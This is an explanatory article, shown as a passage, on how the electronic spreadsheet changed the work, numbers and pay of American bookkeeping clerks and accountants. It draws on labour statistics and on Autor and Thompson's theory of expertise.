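# The Spreadsheet, the Accountant and AI: What Happens to Skilled Work When Software Does Part of It, and Who Profits

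## What did the electronic spreadsheet replace?

An electronic spreadsheet is a program that holds numbers, text and formulas in a grid and recalculates the grid whenever the user changes an entry. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote the first one for personal computers, VisiCalc, which went on sale in October 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 and then Microsoft Excel followed, and within a few years these programs were doing much of the arithmetic that companies had paid bookkeepers and accountants to do on paper.

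The electronic spreadsheet has become a stock example in arguments about machines and skilled office work, partly because bookkeeping clerks in the United States lost jobs while accountants gained them. In the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, the economics writer Tim Harford calls it "a harbinger of what is coming to other white-collar jobs". People now compare the spreadsheet with general-purpose AI, meaning systems, mostly built on large language models, that can do many kinds of mental work instead of one fixed job. How well the comparison holds depends first on which tasks the spreadsheet took over and who had been doing them.

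### Ledger paper and the people who filled it in

For most of its history a spreadsheet was a sheet of paper. The accounting scholar Richard Mattessich, in *Early History of Spreadsheets*, finds the term in a 1952 dictionary for accountants, where it means a worksheet that analyses accounting data by row and by column. The name fits the two facing pages of an open ledger, though some sheets were larger. Alabama Public Radio's *Episode 606 Spreadsheets* describes several taped together. In a magazine article on the new spreadsheet programs, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) describes pale green paper grids with a row for each expense or source of income and a column for each month or year. Totals from one sheet went onto larger sheets, so many other figures could depend on a single one.

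Anyone who changed a figure on a paper spreadsheet had to find and redo everything that depended on it. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant in the 1970s, described the process to the radio reporter Jacob Goldstein in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*. He started with a large eraser, then re-added each column and "cross-added", which means totalling the rows as well and checking that the rows and columns give the same grand total. Sneider reckoned that one small change could take a day.

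Several occupations shared the work. Bookkeeping clerks recorded each sale and payment, reconciled the books with the bank's records and added up the columns. Accountants, who usually had a degree, turned those totals into budgets and financial statements and explained them to whoever ran the business. Auditors were accountants who checked accounts that other people had prepared. Economists who study automation break jobs like these into tasks, such as adding a column or explaining a loss to a client. They use "expertise" to mean the ability to do a particular task that most people cannot do without training. Expertise earns extra pay only while few people have it and somebody wants the result.

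*Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study by Edgar Weinberg (1960), gives some idea of the ratio of clerks to professionals. In the departments that Weinberg's team classified, 719 people posted, checked and maintained records, 492 did computing and statistical work, and 157 held accounting and other professional posts. That is nearly eight of these clerks for every professional. The ratio probably overstates the clerks' share of accounting work in general, because companies had chosen these departments' routine work for their first computers.

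Accountants and clerks divided the work less clearly in smaller businesses. Bricklin recalled, in the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of computing's future* (2012), that small firms in the late 1970s usually did their sums by hand on ledger sheets, and that his father ran a printing shop that way. Levy's article describes Don Jackson, a certified public accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, most of them small businesses. Jackson filled in the sheets himself, in light pencil so that he could erase, and one of his employees checked the figures. The repetitive arithmetic took up much of a clerk's day, and it also took accountants' time away from the work that clients came to them for.

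### One interest rate, seventy-four figures

Jackson gave the example of a client asking what would happen to a billing plan if the interest rate went from 15 to 18 percent. A small invented budget shows why answering such a question was expensive.

A shop owes its bank $40,000 on an overdraft with a limit of $50,000. Each month it sells $30,000 of goods and pays out $27,000 before interest. The bank charges one-twelfth of the annual interest rate each month on the opening balance, and all profit goes to reducing the debt. The budget has ten rows and twelve monthly columns, plus yearly totals for the seven rows where a total makes sense, making 127 figures.

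| Row | January at 15% | January at 18% | Figures to redo over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening overdraft | $40,000 | $40,000 | 11 |
| Sales | $30,000 | $30,000 | 0 |
| Cost of goods | $16,000 | $16,000 | 0 |
| Wages | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0 |
| Rent | $3,000 | $3,000 | 0 |
| Interest | $500 | $600 | 13 |
| Total costs | $27,500 | $27,600 | 13 |
| Profit | $2,500 | $2,400 | 13 |
| Closing overdraft | $37,500 | $37,600 | 12 |
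| Unused credit | $12,500 | $12,400 | 12 |

This one change to the shop makes 74 of the 127 figures wrong. The clerk must redo them in order, because January's closing overdraft is February's opening one and February's interest depends on it. An error in January carries through the next eleven months. When the clerk finishes, the owner learns that interest for the year rises from about $3,849 to about $4,701. If the owner then asks about 16 percent, the clerk must redo 74 figures again. Each new question took as much work as the first, so most people asked fewer than five.

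### Machines before 1979

By the 1950s, large companies were well into automating their accounting departments, that is, transferring tasks from people to machines or programs. Weinberg's team visited 20 private offices that had installed computers between 1954 and 1956, when the machines sold for over $1 million each or rented for over $25,000 a month. The companies used them for payroll, billing and similar bulk work. One manufacturer had needed five days to prepare the pay of 2,000 employees, and with the computer it prepared the pay of 4,000 in two. Within a year of installation, employment in the affected departments had fallen by about 25 percent from about 2,800, though the companies had laid off only nine people. The rest of the fall came from transfers, resignations and retirements, which were easier during an economic boom. In all but one of the 20 offices, the computer replaced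 punched-card and tabulating machines, so the work was already mechanized. Total office employment still grew by 7 percent over four years at the 17 offices with figures, compared with 15 percent for clerical workers nationally. Clerical accounting therefore needed less and less labour for each unit of work two decades before VisiCalc, so the spreadsheet can't explain all of a later fall in clerks' jobs.

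People were still working out figures in pencil in 1978, although Mattessich had published a computerized budget spreadsheet, written in Fortran by his research assistants, in 1964. Daniel Power (2000), in *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets*, judges the accounting spreadsheets of that era difficult and slow to use. Strategic Finance's *The VisiCalc Dawn* puts the cost of the earlier tools, which ran on shared computers, at more than $1,000 a month. Accountants also needed a programmer as a go-between. *Bringing Design to Software* describes a separation between program and data in earlier financial software that amounted to a separation between the programmer and the accountant. A monthly payroll for thousands of people justified the expense, but a one-off budget for a single client, with questions that changed as the client talked, did not, so that irregular arithmetic stayed on paper.

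### From a blackboard to a grid

Bricklin had his idea in the spring of 1978 as a first-year student at Harvard Business School, but accounts of how it came to him differ. Levy says it came during a finance assignment on the effects of one company's purchase of another. Power repeats a version in which a production professor described factory planning boards so long that they ran through several rooms. In Bricklin's own telling, a TED talk transcribed in Amara's *Meet the inventor of the electronic spreadsheet*, students worked out their business cases at night with calculators and sometimes found in class that one early error had made all the later numbers wrong. Sitting there, he imagined a blackboard on which he could erase one number, write in another, and watch the rest change.

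Another push came from a group exercise, which Bricklin described at the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004). He ran downstairs to the computer lab to write a short program for the group's figures, but it took far too long. A friend with a programmable pocket calculator had the answer at once. Bricklin, who had led the design of a word processor at the computer maker Digital, concluded that ordinary programming was the wrong way to answer a question in the middle of a business discussion.

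*An Interview with Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston* (Campbell-Kelly and Ceruzzi, 2004) gives the most detailed account of how Bricklin designed the spreadsheet. A conventional program of the time had one set of statements to read the input, another to do the calculation and a third to lay out the result. Bricklin wanted all of that to happen in the same place on the screen. At first he meant to let people put numbers anywhere, as on a blackboard, but then a formula had no way to refer to them. Asking the user to name every number was too tedious. Letting the computer name them in order of creation ("value 1", "value 2") failed once there were more than a few, because nobody could remember which was where. So he confined the user to a grid, with letters across the top and numbers down the side as on a map, and B7 in a formula pointed to one visible spot. Frankston told the 2004 workshop that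 people tend to get this backwards, and that the grid made the program feasible by reducing flexibility.

Bricklin wrote a working test version in a weekend on a borrowed Apple II, dated 8 October 1978 in his notebook. It had five columns and twenty rows. Frankston then wrote the full program, which fitted into about 20 kilobytes of memory. Barbara Jackson, a Harvard professor, kept telling Bricklin to make it simpler, because senior executives did not do this sort of work and his real competitor was "the back of the envelope". Bricklin recalls in *Visicalc'79* (Bricklin and Frankston, 1984) that he tried the program on a marketing case about Pepsi before it was finished, and could project results five years ahead when two was usual. When the professor asked why he had not used a ratio, he replied that a ratio would have been less exact, but in fact division did not work yet.

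### What the formulas do

In a spreadsheet of the shop's budget, the annual interest rate is in cell B1 and the ten rows are underneath it, with January in column B, December in column M and the yearly totals in column N. The formula for January's interest, in B7, divides B1 by 12 and multiplies the result by the opening overdraft in B2. Cell B8 adds up the four costs, B9 subtracts that total from sales, and B10 subtracts the profit from the opening overdraft. Cell C2, February's opening overdraft, contains only a reference to B10. The user writes January's formulas once and copies them, with small adjustments, across the other months.

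When the user changes B1 from 15 to 18 percent, the program recalculates column B, then column C, and so on to the totals, so that each cell is calculated after the cells it depends on. All 74 figures change on the screen, and the user has retyped only one. Mitch Kapor, who later founded the company behind Lotus 1-2-3, told Power that a grid of cells with formulas in them was probably not new in 1979, and Mattessich's 1964 budget supports him on this. Kapor thought the novelty was joining such a grid to a screen that the user could work on directly, which the personal computer made possible.

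Setting up a budget in a spreadsheet takes at least as much thought as doing it once by hand, and an error in a formula spreads as quickly as a correction. But each later version takes only a few keystrokes, which is why early users associated the program with the phrase "what if". Dick York, a property investor in California, told Levy about modelling a lease under which his business paid a monthly rent plus a share of its profits. Using the model, he found that above a certain point a higher rent would reduce the total payment to the landlord, who had no spreadsheet and did not know this. York probably would not have paid an accountant for the days of pencil work needed to discover it.

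A good part of the work people did with spreadsheets was new, so it replaced nothing. Archie Barrett, who worked on military budgets for a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that before the spreadsheet there was barely time to do the totals. But Frankston noticed that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to run the numbers.

### Twenty hours and fifteen minutes

VisiCalc went on sale on 17 October 1979, and Sneider, who had seen an early version in a computer store, became its first registered owner. Most business people took longer to notice it, and by Bricklin's account the popular business press hardly mentioned electronic spreadsheets for about two years. Lotus 1-2-3, released for the IBM personal computer in January 1983, added charts and simple database functions, and seems to have been the turning point for working accountants. In *The Power of Spreadsheets*,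 John Lacher (1997), a certified public accountant, remembered VisiCalc as proof that an electronic spreadsheet could work and Lotus 1-2-3 as the program that let accountants throw away their columnar pads. Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985, with menus and a mouse, and it became the leading spreadsheet of the 1990s. All three programs kept Bricklin's grid, which office spreadsheets still use today.

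Levy reported on this change as it was happening, in 1984, when he estimated that Americans were about to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in a single year. Jackson, the Cincinnati accountant, had owned an Apple for three years. "I would work for twenty hours," he told Levy of the old method. "With a spreadsheet, it takes me 15 minutes." That is eighty times faster, but it is one man's recollection of one kind of job, and he doesn't say how long the formulas took to set up, so it doesn't show how much more an accountant could do in a year. Still, Levy heard enough similar stories to call Jackson's common, and the shop's budget makes a gain of that size believable for the recalculation itself.

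For a short while, customers and bosses did not realize how quickly an accountant could do the work with a spreadsheet, so they still valued it as if it took as long as before. Levy heard of an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on the desk for two days, then sent it off by courier and was highly praised for working overtime.

The chief financial officer of the Connecticut Mutual Life Insurance Company in Hartford wanted information that his own specialists had trouble producing. He took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home one weekend, and on Monday morning he called the specialists in and showed them how he had got the answer. "He out-teched them," said Theodore Stein, an assistant vice president in the company's data-processing department. The following week the specialists all came down to learn VisiCalc. At the prices Levy gives, the computer cost about $3,000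 and the program under $200.

The people who lost ground that weekend were the specialists in Connecticut Mutual's central computing department, not bookkeeping clerks. Like many large firms, Connecticut Mutual kept its computing in one department, and an executive who wanted an analysis had to ask for it and wait. The specialists' position depended partly on their knowledge of insurance finance and partly on being the only people who could get numbers out of the computers. VisiCalc made their computing skills nearly worthless to a finance chief who could type. It didn't replace their knowledge of insurance finance, but he already had plenty of that himself.

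## What happened to the jobs and pay of the people who kept the books?

Bookkeeping clerks had the most to lose from a program that did arithmetic for almost nothing. The figures usually quoted about them come from *Episode 606* of NPR's podcast *Planet Money* (2015). In Tim Harford's retelling for the BBC, the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, the first full year of VisiCalc's sales.

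These figures are hard to trace to a source. NPR's written summary of the episode contains no numbers, Goldstein gave none in his shorter radio version, and Harford doesn't name a survey. Both men attribute the accountants' gain to recalculating becoming easy, which led people to ask accountants to do more. Harford also writes that spreadsheet programs "put hundreds of thousands of accounting clerks out of work". The figures don't establish this, because the number of clerks can also fall by 400,000 if employers stop replacing those who retire or if statisticians start classifying the same people differently.

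### Counting clerks

Other counts also show a decline. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, a 2025 study of automation and pay, estimate from census data that the number of bookkeeping clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. Turner (2023), in *Worried AI will take your job?*, quotes a comparison by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that starts in 1987, which the bank gives as the year Excel was introduced, though the Macintosh version came out in 1985. In that comparison, the number of clerks fell by about a quarter by 2000, while the number of people in accounting and two related occupations grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' series *Employed full time* includes only clerks who work full time for an employer.

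| Source | Group | Period | First count | Last count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, from *Planet Money* | Clerks | 1980 to about 2015 | not given | not given | 400,000 fewer |
| BBC, from *Planet Money* | Accountants | 1980 to about 2015 | not given | not given | 600,000 more |
| Turner, from Morgan Stanley | Clerks | 1987 to 2000 | about 2 million | just above 1.5 million | nearly 500,000 fewer |
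| Turner, from Morgan Stanley | Accountants and auditors | 1987 to 2000 | about 1.3 million | about 1.5 million | about 200,000 more |
| Turner, from Morgan Stanley | Management analysts and financial managers | 1987 to 2000 | about 0.6 million | about 1.5 million | about 900,000 more |
| Autor and Thompson | Clerks | 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 510,000 fewer |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Clerks, full-time employees only | 2000 to 2004 | 1.112 million | 1.004 million | 108,000 fewer |

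The rows in this table count clerks in different ways, so they don't form one continuous history. Joined together, they would show the number of clerks rising by nearly 400,000 from 1980 to 1987, the spreadsheet's first years, and then falling by almost 900,000 by 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* puts the number of clerks' jobs in 2025 at 1,532,400, which would mean a recovery of more than 400,000 in seven years. Some of the early rise may be real, but the late recovery is almost certainly a matter of definition. The effect of definition is clearer in 2000, when Morgan Stanley's total is about 400,000 higher than the Bureau's count of full-time employees for the same year. That difference is as large as the whole loss in the *Planet Money* claim.

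Much of the disagreement comes from whom the statisticians ask. In the main household survey, interviewers ask people about their work and count each person once, at the job where they work the most hours. In the payroll survey, employers report how many people they pay. That survey counts a worker once for each payroll she is on and leaves out the self-employed, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003).

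A bookkeeper who works two days a week for a garage and one day for a dentist counts as one clerk in the household survey. The payroll survey counts her twice if both businesses have her on staff, and not at all if she invoices them as a freelancer. A count of full-time employees leaves her out either way. These differences matter more for clerks than for, say, bank managers, because small firms often need a bookkeeper for only part of the week.

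Jobs can also be counted by industry, but the figures for accounting and bookkeeping cover only firms that sell accounting services. They include the receptionist at an accounting firm, omit the clerk in a factory's accounts office, and rise whenever a factory sends its books to an outside firm. The industry's growth from 299,000 jobs in 1979 to 520,400 in 1989 is therefore weak evidence that VisiCalc created work for accountants, though a column in the trade publication MediaPost offers it as proof.

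Job labels change too. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans notes that "billing, posting and calculating machine operator" appeared in the census statistics for about a decade and then vanished. He imagines a stock clerk who became a posting machine operator and retired as a stock clerk again, having served the same purpose throughout. "Accountant" has stayed a fairly stable category while the work inside it has changed. If an employer gave its senior bookkeeper the title of accountant when spreadsheets arrived, the statistics could show one clerk fewer and one accountant more, though nobody had left or been hired. None of these sources includes a count of such cases. Autor and Thompson deal with part of the problem by matching the old and new census codes to a common list of 303 occupations, which is a good reason to prefer their figures for the long run.

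The answer also depends on which years are compared, and for accountants the last year matters a great deal. The United States had 1.6 million accountants after the pandemic, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*. If *Planet Money* had done its calculation then, using comparable data, its figure of 600,000 additional accountants would have been less than half as large.

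### What else happened after 1979

Even a perfect count of clerks wouldn't isolate the spreadsheet's effect on them, because the spreadsheet was one of many inventions that automated accounts. Evans lists a century of these, from calculating machines and punched cards through mainframes and databases to cloud software.

The spreadsheet was also a poor fit for much of what clerks did. Autor and Thompson describe the routine part of the job as recording transactions, reconciling bank statements, identifying discrepancies, and compiling tables and graphs. A spreadsheet is very good at tables and graphs, but it takes a separate kind of program, an accounting package, to record a sale once and carry it through to the right accounts. The best known for small firms, QuickBooks, came out in 1992, and its maker, Intuit, aimed it at owners with little or no accounting knowledge. Kim, Sutherland and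 Vetter (2025), in *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change*, cite a 2005 estimate of three million customers. The simplest edition cost $99, and one business owner said the software saved her ten hours a week, a quarter of a full-time clerk's hours. Programs like this probably account for more of the clerks' losses after the early 1990s than Lotus or Excel do.

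The rise in the number of accountants is weak evidence that the spreadsheet helped them, because most occupations were growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by major occupation and sex, 1983 and 2002 annual averages* shows total US employment rising from 100.8 million to 136.5 million, or 35 percent in nineteen years. At that pace, an occupation that kept its share of the workforce would grow by about 23 percent in thirteen years. By Morgan Stanley's figures, the number of accountants grew by about 15 percent between 1987 and 2000. Those figures are so heavily rounded that the true rise could be anything from 7 to 24 percent, but even 24 percent would only roughly match the growth in total employment. The spreadsheet may still have helped accountants by creating work that replaced what it took away.

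Management analysts and financial managers seem to have done better, with growth of about 150 percent. But executives, administrators and managers of every kind nearly doubled between 1983 and 2002, from 10.8 million to 20.6 million, and many of them had little to do with accounts.

In the same official figures, the number of bookkeeping clerks fell while the number of people in office support work as a whole, including clerical jobs, grew from 16.4 million to 18.2 million. Office support work still shrank as a share of employment, from 16.3 to 13.3 percent. But something hurt bookkeeping more than other office work, and accounting software of some kind is the obvious candidate.

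New laws also affected jobs and pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, tightened reporting and audit rules for publicly traded companies. Those companies and their auditors needed more accountants, and they hired from the same pool as other employers.

Kim and colleagues used the law to test whether a shortage of accountants makes firms buy software. To find out when firms adopted a program, they searched the CVs of 33 million people who had worked at 2.4 million private firms for phrases such as "install QuickBooks". States with few accountants for each public company had the fewest to spare when the law came in. In those states accountants' wages rose most, and private firms, which the law did not cover, adopted accounting software faster than elsewhere. Adoption of anti-virus software did not follow this pattern, so the result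 doesn't just reflect firms in those states buying more software of all kinds.

In this case, a law raised the demand for accountants, and the shortage of accountants then increased sales of accounting software. That makes it hard to treat the software as the cause of changes in the number of accountants. A chart of those years would show both rising together, and a reader might well conclude that the software had created the jobs.

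### Pay

Clerks who stayed in the occupation earned more. In Autor and Thompson's data, clerks' average hourly pay, after inflation, rose 39 percent, from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, or a little under 1 percent a year. They attribute the rise to the greater skill needed for the tasks that machines did not take over.

An average like this covers whoever held the job in each year, so it doesn't track the pay of any particular group of people. In an office with ten clerks, six earning $12 an hour and four earning $20, the average is $15.20. If three of the $12 clerks leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to $16.57, although no one has had a raise. If the clerks who did the simplest work were also the most likely to leave, part of the 39 percent must be a change of this kind. The clerks who held the better jobs still received the higher pay, but it did nothing for those who had left.

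A British study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *From Taylorism to Ms Taylor*, Cooper and Taylor (2000) analysed the skills that employers asked for in more than 1,000 advertisements for bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the Glasgow *Herald* between 1974 and 1996. They concluded that the extra pay bookkeepers used to earn for their skill had almost disappeared and that their wages had fallen. They mainly blamed managers, who split the work into small routine pieces and took decisions away from the people doing it, which computers made easier.

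The two studies don't contradict each other outright, since one covers the whole United States up to 2018 and the other covers advertisements in one Scottish newspaper up to 1996. Cooper and Taylor start from a Marxist theory of work that leads them to expect deskilling. An advertisement also shows what an employer wanted from new recruits, which may differ from what its experienced staff did and earned. For American pay, the wage data are the better guide. But the Scottish evidence is a reason to doubt that a clerk's job must become more skilled once software does the routine part, because employers could also use the software to break up the work that was left.

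Evidence on accountants' own pay in the early spreadsheet years is thinner. Caspar David Peter, an associate professor of accounting in Rotterdam, has a project on the question, but it has no results to cite yet. Rotterdam School of Management's *From ledgers to Lotus* (20 October 2026) has a subtitle that suggests an answer, "what the spreadsheet did to accountants' pay", but it announces that Peter has become a fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, with funding for the project. Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* lists his theme as "Spreadsheet Technology and Auditor Wages" and gives no findings.

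### Did the clerks get the new jobs?

Morgan Stanley's figures show nearly 500,000 fewer clerks and about 1.1 million more accountants, analysts and financial managers. Like the other counts above, these are totals for an occupation in a given year, so they don't show whether any clerks moved up into the other jobs. Turner, who finds the figures encouraging on the whole, warns that someone who lost a job as a bookkeeper might never have been able to get one of the others. Research on the clerks suggests that few of them could have made the move.

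Schooling was the most obvious obstacle for clerks who wanted to become accountants. Even now, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists some college but no degree as the typical schooling for a new clerk, while an accountant usually has a degree. By 2009, all but six states had adopted a rule requiring certified public accountants to have 150 credit hours of study, about a year beyond an ordinary degree (Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, *Technological Investment and Accounting*, 2024). A clerk of 45 would have had to study for years, probably while working, to compete with graduates half her age.

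Bookkeepers were mostly women. Cooper and Taylor found that 78 percent of Britain's 1.3 million accounting workers in 1998 were clerical staff, and that 76.5 percent of the clerical staff were women. (The occupation shrank slowly there, since Britain still had about a million accounting clerks nearly twenty years after VisiCalc.) Among the American business graduates Friedman and colleagues studied from 2009 to 2019, 45 percent were women. The countries and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but women probably held a larger share of the jobs that disappeared than of the jobs that replaced them.

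The best evidence on age comes from Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis's study of American workers between 1984 and 2017, summarized in NBER's *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021). They measured how much less likely workers over 50 were to use computers than younger workers in the same occupation. For example, if 70 percent of secretaries in their forties used word processors and only 60 percent of those over 50 did, the gap was 10 percentage points. These gaps peaked in the 1980s and early 1990s, when Lotus and Excel were spreading, and had closed by the mid-2010s.

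Hudomiet and Willis estimate that the gaps raised the rate at which people aged 50 to 69 retired by 1 to 1.4 percentage points a year, from about 8 percent to over 9. If these rates held for ten years, 43 of every 100 workers would still be in work at the lower rate, compared with 37 to 39 at the higher one. A gap of 10 percentage points also cut the annual wages of people who stayed by at least 2.5 percent, and perhaps by as much as 7.

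The gaps did the most harm to women, office workers, people with some college education and those between 60 and 64. An older bookkeeping clerk would typically fit most of these groups. The estimates cover workplace computers in general, so they can't show how much of the harm came from spreadsheets. NBER's summary suggests that computers may have replaced the jobs of office workers such as bookkeepers altogether, and that companies may have seen no point in retraining people so close to retirement.

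Early retirement would also help to explain how an occupation could lose half a million people without mass layoffs. Weinberg's companies had similarly shrunk their accounting departments in the 1950s with hardly any dismissals. A clerk who retires three years early because she doesn't want to learn Lotus, or because nobody offers to teach her, is recorded as an ordinary retiree, not as unemployed.

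### Accounting graduates in the 2010s

More people worked as accountants after the spreadsheet's first decades than before. Friedman and colleagues studied whether software was still good for accountants between 2009 and 2019, and their findings are much less cheerful than the popular story. They started with the decline in accounting majors. In 1990, 22 percent of American undergraduates finishing a business degree had majored in accounting and 10 percent in finance. By 2021, accounting had fallen to 14 percent and finance had risen to 16 percent. Professional bodies tended to blame the shortage of accountants on entry barriers, low pay and a dull image. Friedman and colleagues suspected that employers needed accountants less than before.

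To test this, they combined census records on about 660,000 business graduates with official figures for each industry's spending on software. They compared each group of graduates in an industry with the same group in other years, so that an industry that always employs a lot of accountants couldn't distort the result. Spending on ready-made software typically grew by 11 percent a year. An increase of that size went with 2.4 percent more jobs for finance graduates and nearly 2 percent more for graduates in other business subjects, but only 0.8 percent more for accounting graduates. Software hadn't reduced the number of jobs for accounting graduates, but those jobs had grown more slowly than jobs for other business graduates.

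Slow job growth could still mean there were too few accountants to hire. Pay helps to separate the two explanations, because a shortage of accountants should push up their wages and lower demand for them should not. As software spending rose, finance graduates' pay went up, while accounting graduates' pay stayed flat or fell slightly. In 2009 the median accounting graduate earned about $5,000 a year less than the median finance graduate. By 2021 the difference was $17,000.

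The pattern held when Friedman and colleagues controlled for spending on equipment, which also rises in a boom, and when they compared accounting and finance graduates within the same industry in the same year. These checks make it less likely that the pattern arises only because industries buy more software, and finance graduates do better, when business is good. The link is still a correlation, and it concerns the software of the 2010s, most of it far more elaborate than a spreadsheet. The sample includes only people with degrees, so it doesn't cover the typical clerk.

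Among the oldest quarter of accounting graduates, pay fell as software spending grew. The exception was the group, about 2 percent of accounting graduates, who had also taken a minor in a technical subject such as computing or statistics. Their pay rose by about 1.5 percent with a typical year's growth in software spending.

Students seem to have noticed the pay gap between accounting and finance. In states where it widened, fewer of them chose accounting in the following years, and more chose finance.

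## Why did automation raise pay in one job and lower it in another?

Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping clerks fell and their pay rose. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks, who keep track of goods in shops and warehouses, rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Yet both jobs had involved a lot of routine work that computers could do. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Autor and Thompson developed their theory of expertise to explain how similar automation could have opposite effects.

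Most economists would have expected two jobs with equally large amounts of routine work to fare alike. If employers pay the same price for a skill wherever they use it, cheap computing should have lowered the pay of everyone who did routine calculation. In models that divide the economy's work into tasks, workers similarly lose part of their share of output when a machine takes over their tasks, though higher productivity may make up for some or all of the loss. Other researchers score each job by its "exposure", roughly the share of its tasks that a machine could do, and usually take a high score as a warning of falling pay.

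### Ranked workers and bundled tasks

Autor and Thompson's 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compares the median pay of a crossing guard, $36,370 a year, with that of an air traffic controller, $137,380. Both jobs consist largely of preventing collisions, and lives depend on both. Controllers earn more because few people can do their job, which takes long training, whereas most adults could work as a crossing guard after a short briefing.

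The theory adds two assumptions to this. The first is that expertise is ranked, so anyone who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones. An accountant could fill in for a filing clerk, but not the reverse. The second is that tasks come in bundles, so whoever holds a job must do all of it except the parts a machine does. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel receipts. Most professionals file their own expense claims because only the traveller knows why each expense arose, which makes it hard to hand the whole task to someone lower-paid.

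Together, these assumptions mean that the hardest task left in a job determines who can hold it. Automating an easy task gives the experts more time for the rest of their work without qualifying anyone new, while people who could not do the job before can do it once its hardest task is automated.

### A job with three tasks

Suppose a town has 100 workers, and keeping a shop's books means copying invoices, adding up columns and explaining losses to the owner. Each task takes two hours, so a clerk finishes one set of books in a six-hour day. All 100 workers can copy invoices, 80 can add reliably, and only 10 can explain a loss. Anyone can earn $60 a day doing other work.

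At $120 a set, the town's shops buy ten sets of books a day. The ten qualified people all work as clerks, and each earns $120 a day. The elasticity of demand is 2, meaning that the shops buy about two percent more sets when the price falls by one percent, and at half the price they would buy four times as many. Then a free machine takes over one task. A set of books now needs four hours of work instead of six, so each clerk can finish one and a half sets a day.

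| | Before | Machine copies invoices | Machine explains losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the job | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| People doing it | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Sets of books a day | 10 | 15 | 90 |
| Price of a set | $120 | $98 | $40 |
| Daily pay | $120 | $147 | $60 |

If the machine copies the invoices, the clerks still have to explain losses, so people who can't do that can't join them. The clerks produce 15 sets a day, the shops buy that many at about $98 each, and each clerk earns $147 a day.

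If the machine takes over explaining the losses, 80 people can do the remaining work. Anyone earning $60 elsewhere has a reason to switch while the job pays more than that, and each newcomer increases the supply of books and lowers their price. People stop switching when the job pays $60, by which time 60 people are doing it. The ten original clerks have lost half their pay, although this machine saves them as many hours as the one that copied invoices.

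The experience of inventory clerks seems to roughly match the last column. In Autor and Thompson's account, computers took over their more expert tasks, such as flagging goods priced below the government's support price, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing, which most people can learn quickly. Shops and warehouses may also have needed more clerks for other reasons, but greater demand on its own would have raised pay. Falling pay and rising employment together suggest that more people had become able to do the job.

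Bookkeeping clerks lost mostly basic recording and adding, and kept more of the work that takes problem-solving and specialized knowledge. Their pay rose, as in the middle column, but the number of clerks there stays at ten, while the actual number fell by nearly a third.

### Rising pay, then a sudden drop

Autor and Thompson's formal model covers a whole economy of such jobs. Each trainable task has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and each worker has a level of expertise on the same scale. A worker can do a task if her expertise is at least as high as its difficulty. Machines can do every task up to difficulty *I*, which rises as technology improves. Every job also contains some generic work that needs no training and no machine can do.

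In a job whose hardest task has a difficulty of 0.6, every worker has expertise of exactly 0.6, because less expert workers can't do that task and more expert ones earn more in harder jobs. With the settings Autor and Thompson use for their charts, generic work makes up half of this job. Machines do a quarter of the job when *I* is 0.3 and about 42 percent when it is 0.5. The workers spread their time evenly over the remaining tasks and produce more. Their pay keeps rising as long as machines are productive enough and demand is elastic enough.

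When *I* reaches 0.6, machines can do the hardest task too. Pay immediately drops to what untrained workers earn, and the number of people in the job jumps. If machines keep improving, untrained workers' pay rises slowly with the productivity of the whole economy, while the job gradually loses people to jobs that opened to everyone more recently. So in the model, a long rise in pay doesn't show that a job is safe from automation, because pay keeps rising until machines can do the last expert task.

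The model fits the bookkeeping clerks less well than the plain-language version of the theory does. Thompson told MIT Sloan that automating a job's easiest task narrows the pool of people who do the job and raises their pay. In the model, the hardest task stays the same, so the same people qualify and their number stays constant. It falls only relative to the number in jobs that have just opened up. The model therefore doesn't fully explain why the number of clerks fell by half a million while the workforce grew.

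Autor and Thompson acknowledge part of this gap in a footnote. In their model, a job's requirement is its hardest task, but in the data they measure the average difficulty of all its tasks, which does rise when an easy one disappears. A higher average could well shrink the pool of workers in practice. An office might once have kept a clerk who was bad at explaining losses because there was enough adding up to keep her busy. But she was doing only part of the job, which the model's bundling assumption doesn't allow.

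### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used vocabulary to measure how much expertise a task takes. Two economists at a conference will say "elasticity" because it is short and they expect to be understood, but if they meet on an aeroplane, they will use a longer everyday phrase until they discover that they share a profession. A rare word that appears mainly in one field is therefore a sign of specialist work. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in fiction, journalism, law and medicine, so it is little help in identifying the subject.

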